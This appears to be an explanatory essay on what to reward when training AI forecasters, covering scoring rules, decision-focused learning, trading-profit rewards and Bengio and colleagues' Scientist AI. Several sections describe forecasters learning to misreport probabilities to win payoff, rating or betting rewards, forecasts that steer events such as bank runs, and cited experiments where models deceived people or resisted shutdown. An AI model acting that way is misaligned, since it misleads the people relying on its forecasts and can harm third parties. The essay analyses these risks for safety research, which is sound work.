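# Accuracy or Usefulness: What to Reward When Training AI Forecasters

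## What a forecaster can be rewarded for

An AI forecaster estimates the probability of an event whose outcome nobody knows yet. Forecasters that answer questions about politics, business or sport are usually large language models, programs that learn to write by training on very large collections of text. They answer questions people bet on, such as whether a candidate will win a runoff or whether a coming report will put inflation above 4%. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts a system as a forecasting agent only if its language model contributes to a prediction that someone can later score, which excludes loose commentary about the future. A scorable question specifies the event, a rule for deciding whether it happened and a deadline, and the forecaster answers with a number between 0 and 1.

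Training would be very slow if developers had to wait for events to happen, so they use resolved questions, whose answers the trainer already knows and the model does not. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether the US government would announce, by the end of February 2026, that it was suspending or ending its 50% tariffs on Indian goods. The trainer picks a cutoff of January 15, shows the model only news published up to that day, and determines the answer from later articles. A training setting that limits the model to information available before a chosen past date is called a time-masked environment.

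The method fails if the answer leaks to the model. Xu and colleagues explain that the background material can contain later information, or the model can have seen the result in the text it was first trained on. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small language model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and tested it on 1,265 questions. They dated every test forecast after the last result in the training set, and had another model flag news stories that gave the answer away. They also kept only test questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. If a question asks whether something will happen before December and already has an answer in June, the answer is almost certainly yes, so its inclusion in a test of resolved questions hints at the result.

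### Scoring a probability

Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports a probability of 0.30 that a town's river will flood this spring. We can call that number the forecaster's belief, without implying anything about what goes on inside a language model. The trainer needs a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and a result into a number. A scoring rule is proper if the forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting its belief, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

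The commonest strictly proper rule in this field is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster that says 0.30 scores 0.09 if the town stays dry and 0.49 if it floods. With a belief of 0.30 the expected score is 0.70 × 0.09 + 0.30 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 0.50 scores 0.25 whatever the river does, so the honest answer is better. More generally, a forecaster that believes p and says q has an expected Brier score of

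p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster's report cannot reduce p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty about the river. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for reporting a probability other than the one the forecaster believes, and it is zero only when q equals p.

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is not proper. Suppose a model's evidence supports a 0.30 chance of a flood. If it answers "flood" with probability q and "no flood" otherwise, its average reward is 0.30q + 0.70(1 − q), or 0.70 − 0.40q. This is highest at q = 0, so the model does best by always answering "no flood". *SanSi* (2026) similarly argues that, for a model that chooses among fixed options, a right-or-wrong reward trains the answer and not the probability. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that the resulting model will be overconfident.

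Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster says 0.30, the event happens about 30% of the time. Researchers usually measure calibration error by sorting forecasts into ten bins, comparing the average stated probability in each bin with the share of events that happened, and averaging the gaps. A forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing between questions. In the 2026 test set of Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 28.5% of the 965 questions resolved to yes, so a forecaster that answered 0.285 every time would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of about 0.204. Their language model had a better Brier score, 0.186, even before they trained it, despite a calibration error of 0.110. Training on the Brier score brought the model to 0.165. The Brier score rewards calibration, but it also rewards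 telling likely events from unlikely ones, which a constant answer cannot do.

### How reward changes the model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. In the form most of these projects use, the model writes several answers to the same question, each with its own reasoning and final probability. The trainer scores each answer, subtracts the group's average score, and adjusts the model so that answers that scored above average become more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Nobody has to grade the reasoning separately, because the same adjustment reinforces whatever reasoning led to a better-scoring probability. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) gives the example of a hard problem with 31 wrong solutions and one right one, where the update strongly reinforces the reasoning behind the right one.

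Forecasting is harder, because one result is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. Suppose the model gives four answers about the flood, 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90. With the negative Brier score as the reward, each answer's reward differs from the group's average by the following amounts (a plus sign means that the answer becomes more frequent).

| Stated probability | If no flood | If flood | On average, at a true probability of 0.30 |
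|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +0.28 | −0.42 | +0.07 |
| 0.30 | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.11 |
| 0.50 | +0.04 | +0.14 | +0.07 |
| 0.90 | −0.52 | +0.38 | −0.25 |

If the spring is dry, the update favours 0.10 most, and if it is wet, 0.90. The honest answer, 0.30, does best only over many questions.

Levy tested how many questions it takes using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. He treated each answer as the percentage chance of a yes and replaced it with a yes or no drawn at random with that probability. In one run the model learned nearly as well as it did from the true answers, but in another it learned little more than the required format. Levy concluded that single results are a poor training signal and used current market prices as the target instead. That conclusion looks too strong for larger efforts, since Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues got their improvement from 7,076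 resolved questions and no market prices. However, their model was about eighty times the size of Levy's smallest, so the two experiments don't show how much of the difference comes from scale.

The update rule also affects what forecasts a model learns to make. In 2025, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues first used a standard version that divides each reward by the spread of rewards within its group. This shrank the rare, heavy penalties for confident mistakes, and 39.3% of the model's forecasts ended up below 10% or above 90%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, but the model sometimes produced gibberish until the team added further checks. So a strictly proper reward makes honest forecasting the best strategy in theory, but a finite training run may not find it.

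### Match, payoff and event

The rewards discussed so far depend only on the stated probability and the result of the event. Training with such a reward is called accuracy-only training. To see what else a trainer might reward, suppose the town must decide whether to move goods and vehicles to high ground. Moving them costs 2, and a flood that reaches them costs 10. If the probability p of a flood is 0.30, the expected loss without protection is 10 × 0.30 = 3, so the town should move them. Protection is worth its cost whenever 10p > 2, which means whenever p is above 0.20.

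A trainer could reward the payoff of that decision. If the town protects itself whenever the forecast exceeds 0.20, a forecast of 0.30 costs it 2 and a forecast of 0.10 costs it 3 on average. The honest forecast of 0.30 is still among the best, but a forecast of 0.90 also costs 2, so this reward gives the model no reason to prefer 0.30 to 0.90. The difference would matter to a neighbour whose protection costs 5. At 0.30 the neighbour should go unprotected, with an expected loss of 3, but at 0.90 it would pay 5 for protection.

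When the costs are fixed in advance and the question has already resolved, payoff and accuracy are closer than they look. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues write a family of proper scores as weighted sums over every possible threshold, and equal weights give the Brier score up to a constant. In the flood example, the Brier score therefore averages the avoidable losses of towns with every possible ratio of protection cost to flood damage, while the payoff reward covers only the town with a threshold of 0.20. A usefulness reward depends on the results of using a forecast, such as a decision's payoff, a profit or a user's rating. It differs more from an accuracy reward when real people make the decision, because it then depends on anything that influenced them, including how persuasive the explanation was.

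Finally, a trainer could reward a particular outcome, for example by giving 1 point whenever the town stays dry. On a resolved question this teaches the model nothing, because the outcome is fixed, all four answers earn the same reward, and subtracting the average leaves zero. The reward can affect training once forecasts reach people who can change the event. Suppose the operator of an upstream dam lowers the reservoir whenever the forecast passes 0.50. A forecast of 0.90 then earns more than one of 0.30, whatever the evidence supports. A reward for floods, perhaps set by somebody who has bet on one, would favour any forecast low enough to keep the operator from acting. Even a Brier reward can encourage this kind of steering if the trainer computes it on live forecasts that influence their own results, which is a good reason to care whether the questions were already resolved.

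### Two meanings of "outcome-based"

Much of the writing on this subject calls all of these rewards "outcome-based", which in the forecasting literature means scored against what happened. The 2025 paper by Turtel, Franklin and colleagues has the phrase in its title, and its core reward is the negative Brier score, with −1 for an answer that contains no readable probability. In the larger runs the team also deducted points for gibberish and missing explanations, and could add a little for a good explanation. The reward did not depend on profit or on anyone's decisions. The team simulated trading on the model's forecasts only as a test after training. *FutureWorld* (2026), a training environment for forecasters that search for information, has "real-world outcome rewards" in its subtitle, and these are also negative Brier scores.

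In safety writing, outcome-based training usually means rewarding a system for what it brings about. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from a research organisation that builds AI tools for reasoning, contrasts supervising the steps of a task with supervising its final results. Its example of an outcome-based business adviser learns about trades, product launches and hiring from business returns, so it is rewarded for payoffs. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) describes an assistant that is rewarded for users' overall satisfaction and could therefore gain by changing the users. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, warn that training which optimises "for downstream outcomes" may produce goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. Their concern covers rewards for payoffs and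 rewards for the event itself.

Bengio and colleagues do draw the line that the shared vocabulary blurs. Training may penalise their predictor for forecasting the future differently from what the evidence supports, but not for causing a future that somebody dislikes; they call a training process that respects this consequence-invariant. By that standard a Brier reward on resolved questions seems acceptable, since nothing the model writes can alter a result that is already in. (They would still object to the model of Turtel, Franklin and colleagues on other grounds. It began as an ordinary language model, and their own design rules out that starting point.)

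The term "outcome-based" can mislead in two ways. A reader who knows the safety argument may mistake "outcome-based" forecasting for what that argument warns against. A developer who adds trading profit to the reward can keep using the label, with published forecasting papers as apparent precedent. Ought's definition adds to the confusion because it covers any neural network that learns by reducing its error, including a forecaster trained on the Brier score. It is clearer to say each time whether a system was scored against what happened or rewarded for what its forecast caused.

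People who agree on all these definitions still disagree about what to reward. Supporters of usefulness rewards hold that a forecast matters only through what people do with it, so training should reward good decisions, profit or user satisfaction. Bengio and colleagues, and others who would reward only accuracy, reply that a model rewarded for consequences will learn to pursue them, and that people can make the decisions separately. Others doubt that an accuracy-only restriction can survive commercial pressure, even if it has merit. Ought predicted in 2022 that there would be strong pressure to optimise the components of most digital systems for global metrics. The dispute depends on three questions. The first is whether forecasters that search and use tools have already become goal-directed under an accuracy reward. The second is whether an accurate forecaster with a separate decision step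 (a rule or model that turns a probability and stated costs into an action) can compete with a system trained directly on payoffs. The third is whether anyone can check that a developer rewards accuracy alone and continues to do so.

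## The case for rewarding forecasts for usefulness

Weather forecasters argued about what makes a forecast good long before language models made forecasts. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three kinds of goodness. A forecast has consistency if it matches the forecaster's own judgement, quality if it matches what then happens, and value if it brings economic or other benefits to people who use it to make decisions. The WMO, the United Nations' weather agency, uses the same division in its guidance on checking forecasts.

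Training only for accuracy rewards what Murphy calls quality, the match between forecasts and outcomes. If the score is strictly proper, a forecaster also gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes, which Murphy calls consistency. Supporters of usefulness rewards would instead reward value, the benefit to people who use the forecast, since a town buys a flood forecast to save its goods.

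Rewarding forecasts for usefulness matters because forecasters make errors, and two errors of the same size can have very different consequences. If forecasters were perfect, it would make no difference, because a town that knows the true chance of a flood can work out its best action without further help. *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial by Liu (2026), shows that this holds for any decision whose loss is linear in the uncertain quantity, since the decision-maker needs only the correct average.

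In the previous section's example, protecting the town's goods costs 2 and an unprotected flood costs 10, so protection is worth its cost when the chance of a flood is above 0.20. Suppose the true chance is 0.25, and model A forecasts 0.18 while model B forecasts 0.45. A is more accurate, since its expected Brier score is worse than that of the true probability by (0.18 − 0.25)² = 0.0049, while B's is worse by (0.45 − 0.25)² = 0.04, about eight times as much. But a town that relies on A leaves its goods where they are and expects to lose 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, while a town that relies on B moves them and pays 2.

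The Brier score does not capture this, because its penalty depends on the size of an error and not on where it falls. If the true chance were 0.60 and A forecast 0.53, the error would again be 0.07, but the town would lose nothing. A trainer choosing between A and B on accuracy alone picks the model that leaves the town worse off by 0.5 in an average spring.

### Training on the decision

Operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, has turned this observation into a method. The field's usual practice is to predict first and optimise afterwards. A delivery company, for example, trains a model to predict the travel time on every road, then gives the predictions to a program that finds the fastest route. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, objected that the training ignores the route. The same error that does no harm on a road no sensible route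 would use can send every van the wrong way at a critical junction.

Their alternative was to train the predictor on decision error, defined as the true cost of the action the prediction leads to minus the cost of the best action in hindsight. For the town, the decision error is 8 if it stays unprotected and the river floods, because it loses 10 when it could have paid 2. It is 2 if the town protects itself and the spring is dry, and zero otherwise. If the true chance of a flood is 0.25, model A has an expected decision error of 0.25 × 8 = 2 and model B has one of 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, so training on decision error would favour B.

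Training a predictor on the quality of the decisions made from its predictions is now called decision-focused learning. The name comes from *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline* (2018), in which Wilder and colleagues applied the idea to problems with discrete choices. They found that their method often improved decisions even though its predictions were less accurate by standard measures.

The gain from rewarding usefulness is easiest to see when a model is too simple for its subject. Suppose light, medium and heavy snow are equally common, and the true chances of a flood the following spring are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70, respectively. The forecasting model is a straight line, so it must raise its probability by the same amount for each step up in snow. The table compares the most accurate line with one that suits the town's costs.

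| Snow | True chance | Most accurate line | Line that suits the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Heavy | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Average excess Brier score | | 0.020 | 0.058 |
| Average cost to the town | | 1.67 | 1.33 |

The most accurate line spreads its error across snow levels, so it gives a forecast of 0.30 after medium snow. The town then pays 2 for protection when going without would cost it 1 on average. The other line is badly wrong about heavy snow, giving 0.30 instead of 0.70, but the town would protect itself at either forecast. With this line, the town pays 1.33 on average, the same as if it knew the true chances.

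Liu gives a similar example with two roads, one with a fixed cost of 1 and one whose cost varies with the weather and travel conditions. A line fitted by least squares (which minimises squared error) explains the data much better than a rival line, but it puts the point at which a driver should change roads at 4 on the scale of conditions, when the right point is near 1. The rival line gets that point about right.

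Elmachtoub and Grigas described their method as producing "'better' wrong predictions" that lead the optimiser to a near-optimal answer. In their experiments on finding the shortest path through a network, the benefit generally grew as the model became less suited to the data. When the true relationship was highly nonlinear, a linear model trained with their method beat random forests, a much more flexible technique. Elmachtoub, Liang and McNellis (2020), in *Decision Trees for Decision-Making under the Predict-then-Optimize Framework*, reported a similar result for decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. Their trees were much simpler than trees trained for accuracy and led to better decisions. Supporters can count the simplicity as a further benefit, because people can read and check a small tree.

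The approach also changes which data are worth collecting. Liu points out that, in the example with two roads, observations near the switching point reduce decision errors, while observations far from it mostly improve predictions that already lead to the right choice. Someone training a forecaster for the town would similarly choose many resolved questions on which the evidence supports a probability near 0.20, and few on which the river was almost certain to stay low.

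One practical obstacle matters less for language models than it did for the operations researchers. Decision error jumps when a prediction crosses a threshold and is flat everywhere else, so the usual training methods can't use its slope to improve the prediction. Elmachtoub and Grigas had to derive a smoother substitute. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each answer, so a trainer can calculate the reward directly from the town's costs.

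The flat stretches still slow learning. When the town's payoff is the reward, the four answers from the previous section (0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90) get only two different rewards. In a dry spring, 0.10 gets 1.5 more than the group's average and each of the others gets 0.5 less. In a flood, 0.10 gets 6 less than the average and each of the others gets 2 more. If all four answers had been above 0.20, they would have gotten the same reward and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

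### When training on decisions helps

How much the method helps depends on whether some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true probabilities. Statisticians call a family of models well specified if such a setting exists and misspecified if not. The straight line in the snow example is misspecified because no line passes through 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70.

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compared three ways to get from data to a decision. Estimating first means fitting a model to the data and then taking the best decision according to the model. They fit the model by picking the parameters that make the observed data most probable. For yes-or-no events, this is the same as training on the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened,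 so estimating first is a form of accuracy-only training. Integrated training, which is decision-focused learning, picks the parameters whose decisions would have cost least on the past data. Sample average approximation uses no model and picks the decision that would have cost least in the past. A town using it would check its records to see whether it would have paid less by always protecting itself or by never doing so.

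Each method is judged by its regret, the expected cost of its decision minus that of the best possible one. When the model is well specified, all three regrets shrink towards zero as the data grow, and estimating first does best. For any given level of regret, once the data are plentiful, estimating first is no more likely than integrated training to exceed it. Estimating first does better because it uses all the information in the data, while a decision's cost reveals only whether the forecast was on the right side of a threshold.

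When the model is misspecified, the order reverses. More data cannot fix the model, so estimating first converges on the version that fits the data best, while integrated training converges on the version that leads to the lowest costs. In the snow example, a town that estimates first would keep paying 0.33 too much in an average spring, however many years of records it had. Sample average approximation does best in theory because it doesn't assume a model. However, Elmachtoub and colleagues note that it does not easily extend to decisions that depend on circumstances such as this winter's snow.

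The ranking in the 2023 result flips as soon as the model is even slightly wrong, which is awkward because every practical model is. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, called that comparison "discontinuous" and replaced it with one that depends on how wrong the model is. They found that integrated training settles at a regret no higher than that of estimating first, and that with a misspecified model it can also settle faster. When it does, a hundred times as much data cuts its remaining excess regret by a factor of about 100, against about 10 for estimating first. If the model is nearly right, estimating first keeps a small advantage, mainly because it makes very large regrets rarer. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) likewise found that the ranking depends on the size of the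 misspecification relative to the noise in the data. When the misspecification is severe, choosing the decision straight from the data beats integrated training, which beats estimating first.

Supporters can fairly say that these results explain why a more accurate model can be less useful, and that no amount of data fixes this if the model is too simple. The results are weaker evidence about language models. The 2023 theorem for well-specified models applies only to models with no more parameters than there are quantities to decide, whereas a language model has billions of parameters and the town has one decision to make. It is also unclear whether a model that large is misspecified in the relevant sense. Its errors may come from too little training data or from evidence it failed to find, which the theorems on misspecification do not cover.

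The possible gain also shrinks as forecasters improve. A forecast that is off by e can mislead the town only if the forecast and the true chance lie on opposite sides of 0.20, so the true chance must be within e of 0.20. The wrong action costs 10 times the distance between the true chance and 0.20, so it costs at most 10e. Model A's error of 0.07 could have cost the town at most 0.7, and it did cost 0.5. An error of 0.01 could cost at most 0.1, and only in springs when the chance of a flood was within 0.01 of 0.20. That is a small amount for this town, but a supporter would reply that the same error could cost a large amount in a city with a thousand times as much to lose.

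### Payoffs that keep forecasts honest

The standard objection to usefulness rewards is that a model rewarded for consequences will give whatever forecast brings the best consequences, whether or not it matches the evidence. The objection concerns what Murphy called consistency, and it applies only to usefulness rewards that are not proper scores.

A user's payoff is a proper score if the user takes the forecast at face value and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff according to it. If the forecaster reports its belief, the user picks the best action given that belief. If it reports anything else, the user picks either the same action or one that is no better given that belief. Misreporting therefore can't raise the payoff the forecaster expects. The argument works for any number of actions and any stated payoffs.

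For a choice between acting and not acting, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, write the user's threshold as

cost of acting needlessly ÷ (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act).

The town's two errors cost 2 and 8, so it should act at any probability above 2 ÷ (2 + 8) = 0.20. In one of their examples, a college considers academic support for a student who may drop out. Needless support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the college should offer support at any dropout probability above 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 0.091.

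Someone who worries about honesty should therefore see model B differently. Payoff training rewards B's forecast of 0.45 more than A's 0.18, but it never rewards 0.45 more than the true probability of 0.25, since both lead the town to protect itself. The drawback is that the score is proper but not strictly proper, so other forecasts can tie with the true probability for the best expected score.

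A trainer can remove the drawback by making the reward the negative Brier score plus the town's payoff multiplied by a positive weight w. An honest report maximizes both parts in expectation, and no other report does as well on the Brier part, so the combined reward is strictly proper at any such weight. The weight still affects how heavily the reward penalizes different errors. B's Brier score is 0.0351 worse than A's, but its payoff is 0.5 higher, so B ranks above A once w exceeds 0.0351 ÷ 0.5, or about 0.07. A model that forecast 0.25 would beat both at every weight.

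The case for usefulness rewards is strongest when the trainer uses resolved questions, fixes the costs in advance, computes the payoff with a decision rule that responds optimally to the forecast, and adds that payoff to a strictly proper score. Training then puts extra weight on the probabilities that matter to the user without giving the model a reason to distort its forecasts.

The guarantee concerns what the reward favours, and a model may still fall short of it. Yamin and colleagues found that small language models shifted their stated beliefs when payoffs appeared in the question, even though the evidence was the same. A trainer can avoid this cue by hiding the payoffs from the model and applying them after it gives its probability. Yamin and colleagues trained models to keep the belief they had stated without payoffs and to choose the action that followed from it, which differs from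 decision-focused learning.

### Profit from betting

Developers who want to reward forecasters for usefulness are most likely to choose trading profit, because prediction markets supply a price and a clear result. Supporters of this reward can also cite *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reports that benchmarks consistently show that strong probability scores do not translate into profitable trades. Whether a profit reward keeps forecasts honest depends on how the trader sizes its bets and what the trainer counts as profit.

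The strongest argument uses the Kelly criterion, a rule for what share of one's money to bet. Suppose a contract sells for m and pays 1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A trader that forecasts a probability q above m stakes the fraction (q − m) ÷ (1 − m) of its money. If q is the true probability, this stake makes the logarithm of the trader's wealth grow fastest in the long run.

A little algebra connects the rule to accuracy. If the event happens, the trader's wealth is multiplied by q/m, and if it does not, by (1 − q)/(1 − m). (When q is below m, the trader bets against the event and the result is the same.) Taking logarithms gives

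change in log wealth = log score of the forecast − log score of the market price.

The log score is strictly proper, and the forecaster cannot affect the market's part of log wealth as long as the bet is too small to move the price. Training on log wealth therefore amounts to training on accuracy. With the form of reinforcement learning described earlier, even each individual update is identical, because every answer in a group faces the same price and the same result, so subtracting the group's average removes the market's part.

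Suppose that the price is 0.40 and the forecaster believes 0.60. An honest report leads to a stake of one third of the trader's money, which grows to 1.5 times its size or shrinks to two thirds. The expected change in log wealth is

0.60 × ln(1.5) + 0.40 × ln(0.667) = 0.081.

If the forecaster exaggerates and says 0.80, the stake doubles to two thirds. The money either doubles or falls to a third of its starting amount, and the expected change is −0.024. By this measure, the exaggeration turns a good bet into a losing one, even though the forecaster has the direction right.

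Seemingly minor changes to the reward destroy this property. The next table gives the expected reward for three reports under four versions of "profit", with the price still at 0.40 and the belief at 0.60. The last two rows measure plain profit as a share of the trader's money.

| Reward | Says 0.60 | Says 0.80 | Says 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log wealth, full Kelly stake | 0.081 | −0.024 | unlimited loss |
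| Log wealth, a quarter of the Kelly stake | 0.036 | 0.061 | 0.076 |
| Plain profit, full Kelly stake | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Plain profit, fixed stake of a tenth | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Traders often stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount because their probability estimates may be wrong. Wang and colleagues use a quarter in their own trading system and call scaling down the standard correction. This is a sensible precaution for a trader, but as a training reward it encourages the forecaster to exaggerate, because overstating its belief brings the stake back up. In this example, its best report is 1.00. Wang and colleagues do not run this risk because they keep the forecasts fixed and change only the trading rules, but a developer who trained a forecaster on the log wealth of such a system would.

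Plain profit with a full Kelly stake also makes certainty the best report, because each extra unit staked at a favourable price adds to the expected profit and nothing penalises the risk of ruin. A fixed stake avoids this distortion. The trader then chooses only whether to buy, which makes it an optimal user of the kind described above, and any report above 0.40 earns the same reward. Mixing this reward with a Brier score keeps forecasts honest, but mixing in either of the two rewards above it in the table does not.

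### Payoffs that reward misreporting

People often use a poor rule to decide when to act on a forecast. Suppose the town protects itself only if the forecast is at least 0.50, perhaps because its council reads anything lower as "probably not", and the true chance of a flood is 0.30. If the model forecasts 0.30, the town goes unprotected and its expected loss is 3. If the model forecasts 0.50, the town pays 2 for protection. The false forecast improves the town's expected payoff by 1 but worsens the expected Brier score by (0.50 − 0.30)² = 0.04.

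A trainer who uses the negative Brier score plus w times the payoff therefore gets honest reports only while w is below 0.04. This threshold depends on the units. If one unit of the town's costs stands for $1,000, a weight of 0.00004 per dollar is enough to make the report dishonest.

The tipping weight falls as the true chance approaches 0.50. It is 0.125 at a true chance of 0.25, 0.04 at 0.30, and 0.005 at 0.40. With a weight of 0.125, the model does best to say 0.50 whenever the true chance lies between 0.25 and 0.50, so events it forecasts at 0.50 would happen less than half the time.

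Supporters can reasonably reply that the town really is better off by 1. A doctor who knows that a patient ignores mild warnings might speak more strongly than the evidence requires, and some people would call that good judgement. On this view the honest forecast failed, because the town's goods got wet even though the forecast was accurate.

The reply works only for one user with one fixed mistake. The neighbour from the previous section, whose protection costs 5, is right to act at 0.50. Seeing the same forecast, the neighbour would pay 5 to avoid an expected loss of 3, so the false report would cost the neighbour 2 to save the town 1. The town may also learn from experience that a forecast of 0.50 overstates the risk, and wait for 0.60 before it acts. The model would then have to report 0.60, which would earn it more reward than reporting 0.30 once w exceeds 0.09. Telling the council that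 its threshold should be 0.20 would bring the town the same benefit while keeping the forecast at 0.30.

Training on resolved questions prevents a forecaster from influencing the event, but it can still learn to influence the user's decision. For example, if a simulated town uses the wrong probability threshold to decide when to prepare for a flood, the model may be rewarded for saying 0.50 instead of its true estimate, even though the outcome is already known. To keep reports honest, the trainer must also compute the payoff with a decision rule that responds optimally to the stated probability.

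### Ratings and clicks

User satisfaction is the easiest measure of usefulness to collect. Users can rate a forecast at once, and a company can count clicks and renewed subscriptions without waiting for the event. But a rating given before the result is known depends on the stated probability, the explanation and the user's tastes, not on the result. The forecast with the best expected rating is therefore the same whether the true chance is 0.10 or 0.90. The exception is when users can judge the evidence themselves, but users who can do that well have little need for a forecaster.

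Mixing ratings with an accuracy reward reduces the damage without removing it. Suppose the council likes reassuring forecasts, so the rating's part of the reward falls steadily by a total of 0.10 as the forecast goes from 0 to 1. If the rest of the reward is the negative Brier score, a model that believes the probability is p does best by reporting p − 0.05. When the true chance is 0.22, the model forecasts 0.17, and the town leaves its goods in place at an expected loss of 2.2, when it could have paid 2 to move them.

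The council would like the forecast but be worse off for following it. More training questions would not correct the bias, because the reward favors it on every question. A developer who tracked only the Brier score might also miss the bias, since it adds just 0.0025 to the score, far less than model A's advantage over model B.

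## The case for keeping accuracy as the only reward

In the last example, the council's preference for reassuring forecasts lowered the model's reported probability by 0.05, although nobody had asked the model to mislead anyone. Bengio and colleagues attribute small distortions like this one and the most serious risks from AI to the same cause. Several of them, including Bengio, work at LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build AI systems that are safe by design.

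One argument for rewarding only accuracy is that training reinforces whatever scores well. If the score depends on what people do after reading a forecast, training favours anything that moves them in the rewarded direction, such as a higher number, a frightening explanation or a missing caveat. Nobody has to plan this, and the developer may not notice it, because each answer still looks like an ordinary forecast. Bengio and colleagues use the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified.

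Bengio and colleagues think that language models learn to pursue goals in two stages of training. Models first learn to imitate human text, which is full of people pursuing goals. Training then rewards the answers that human evaluators prefer, which favours answers that influence evaluators. The danger grows with ability, because money, influence and not being switched off help with almost any goal. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which language models deceived people or resisted shutdown. Those models had been through both stages, so the experiments don't show what a usefulness reward would do on its own. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Bengio said that neither he nor anyone else could guarantee that current methods would fail, but that even a 1% chance of disaster was unacceptable to him.

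### A predictor trained on a fixed record

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative called Scientist AI. Its core is a predictor that takes a statement, such as "it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that it is true. The predictor learns to explain a dataset that is collected beforehand and does not change during training. The ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior, the probability one gets by starting with a broad set of hypotheses and giving more weight to those that explain the data better.

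Most of the data is text that people wrote, some of it false or self-serving, so the trainer turns every record into a true statement. A direct measurement, a program's output or a proven theorem enters the dataset as a fact. Everything else is recorded as a claim that somebody made, so "the levee is sound" becomes "a council member said on 3 March that the levee is sound". This step is called contextualization.

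The predictor must also estimate whether the claim is true. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.50 that the levee is sound. The council member would call the levee sound with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.8 if it isn't, because officials rarely admit to bad levees. By Bayes' rule, the statement raises the probability only to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53. An inspection that passes 90% of sound levees and 10% of unsound ones would raise it to 0.90. A language model trained on the raw text could instead learn to call levees sound because people usually do. Bengio and colleagues expect contextualization to remove the pressure to imitate people, and with it one source of unwanted goals.

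The predictor only returns probabilities. Ordinary code around it, called the scaffold, handles any searching, tool use or decisions, and people can read and audit that code. The scaffold also runs a guardrail, which has the predictor estimate how likely some harm named by the designers is if the system releases an answer and if it does not. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the system returns no prediction.

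The guardrail measures how much an answer adds to the risk of harm that would exist anyway. It compares the log-odds of harm with and without the answer, where log-odds are the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p) and p is the chance of harm. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by about 3.7. If the chance were already 28%, the increase would be only about 0.1, and the guardrail might let the answer through.

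### Consequence invariance

The guardrail takes consequences into account, but the training does not. In its basic form, consequence invariance means that nothing in the objective, the update rule or the choice among saved versions of the model may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what follows from deploying its answers. This covers consequences that have happened, that a model predicts or that the developer wants.

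This excludes some accuracy rewards too. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result. He can forecast a loss and then throw the game. A forecaster could do something similar if depositors withdraw their money from a bank whenever a published forecast puts its chance of failing above 0.50. Suppose the bank fails with probability 0.99 if they withdraw and 0.05 if they don't. A forecast of 0.05 then has an expected Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, while a forecast of 0.99 has an expected score of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster scores nearly five times better by causing the withdrawals.

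Removing live forecasts from the training reward is not enough to prevent this. Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and pick one to release. Suppose two checkpoints do equally well on past questions, but one would forecast 0.05 for such banks and the other 0.99. A developer who tries both on live questions and keeps the one with the lower error will choose the one that causes bank runs. Bengio and colleagues therefore allow developers to choose checkpoints only by measures computed from the fixed dataset, not by error measured after deployment. Their rule also seems to exclude a harmless test in which the developer keeps live forecasts secret until the events have happened. Losing that test would matter because secret live forecasts are the surest protection against leaked answers.

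The authors also give a mathematical definition. Take every possible history of the world, with the probability that the predictor's starting assumptions (the prior) give it. Let σ be any reshuffling of these histories that leaves the past alone and changes no probability. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ and every question it can answer both before and after the reshuffling,

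Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

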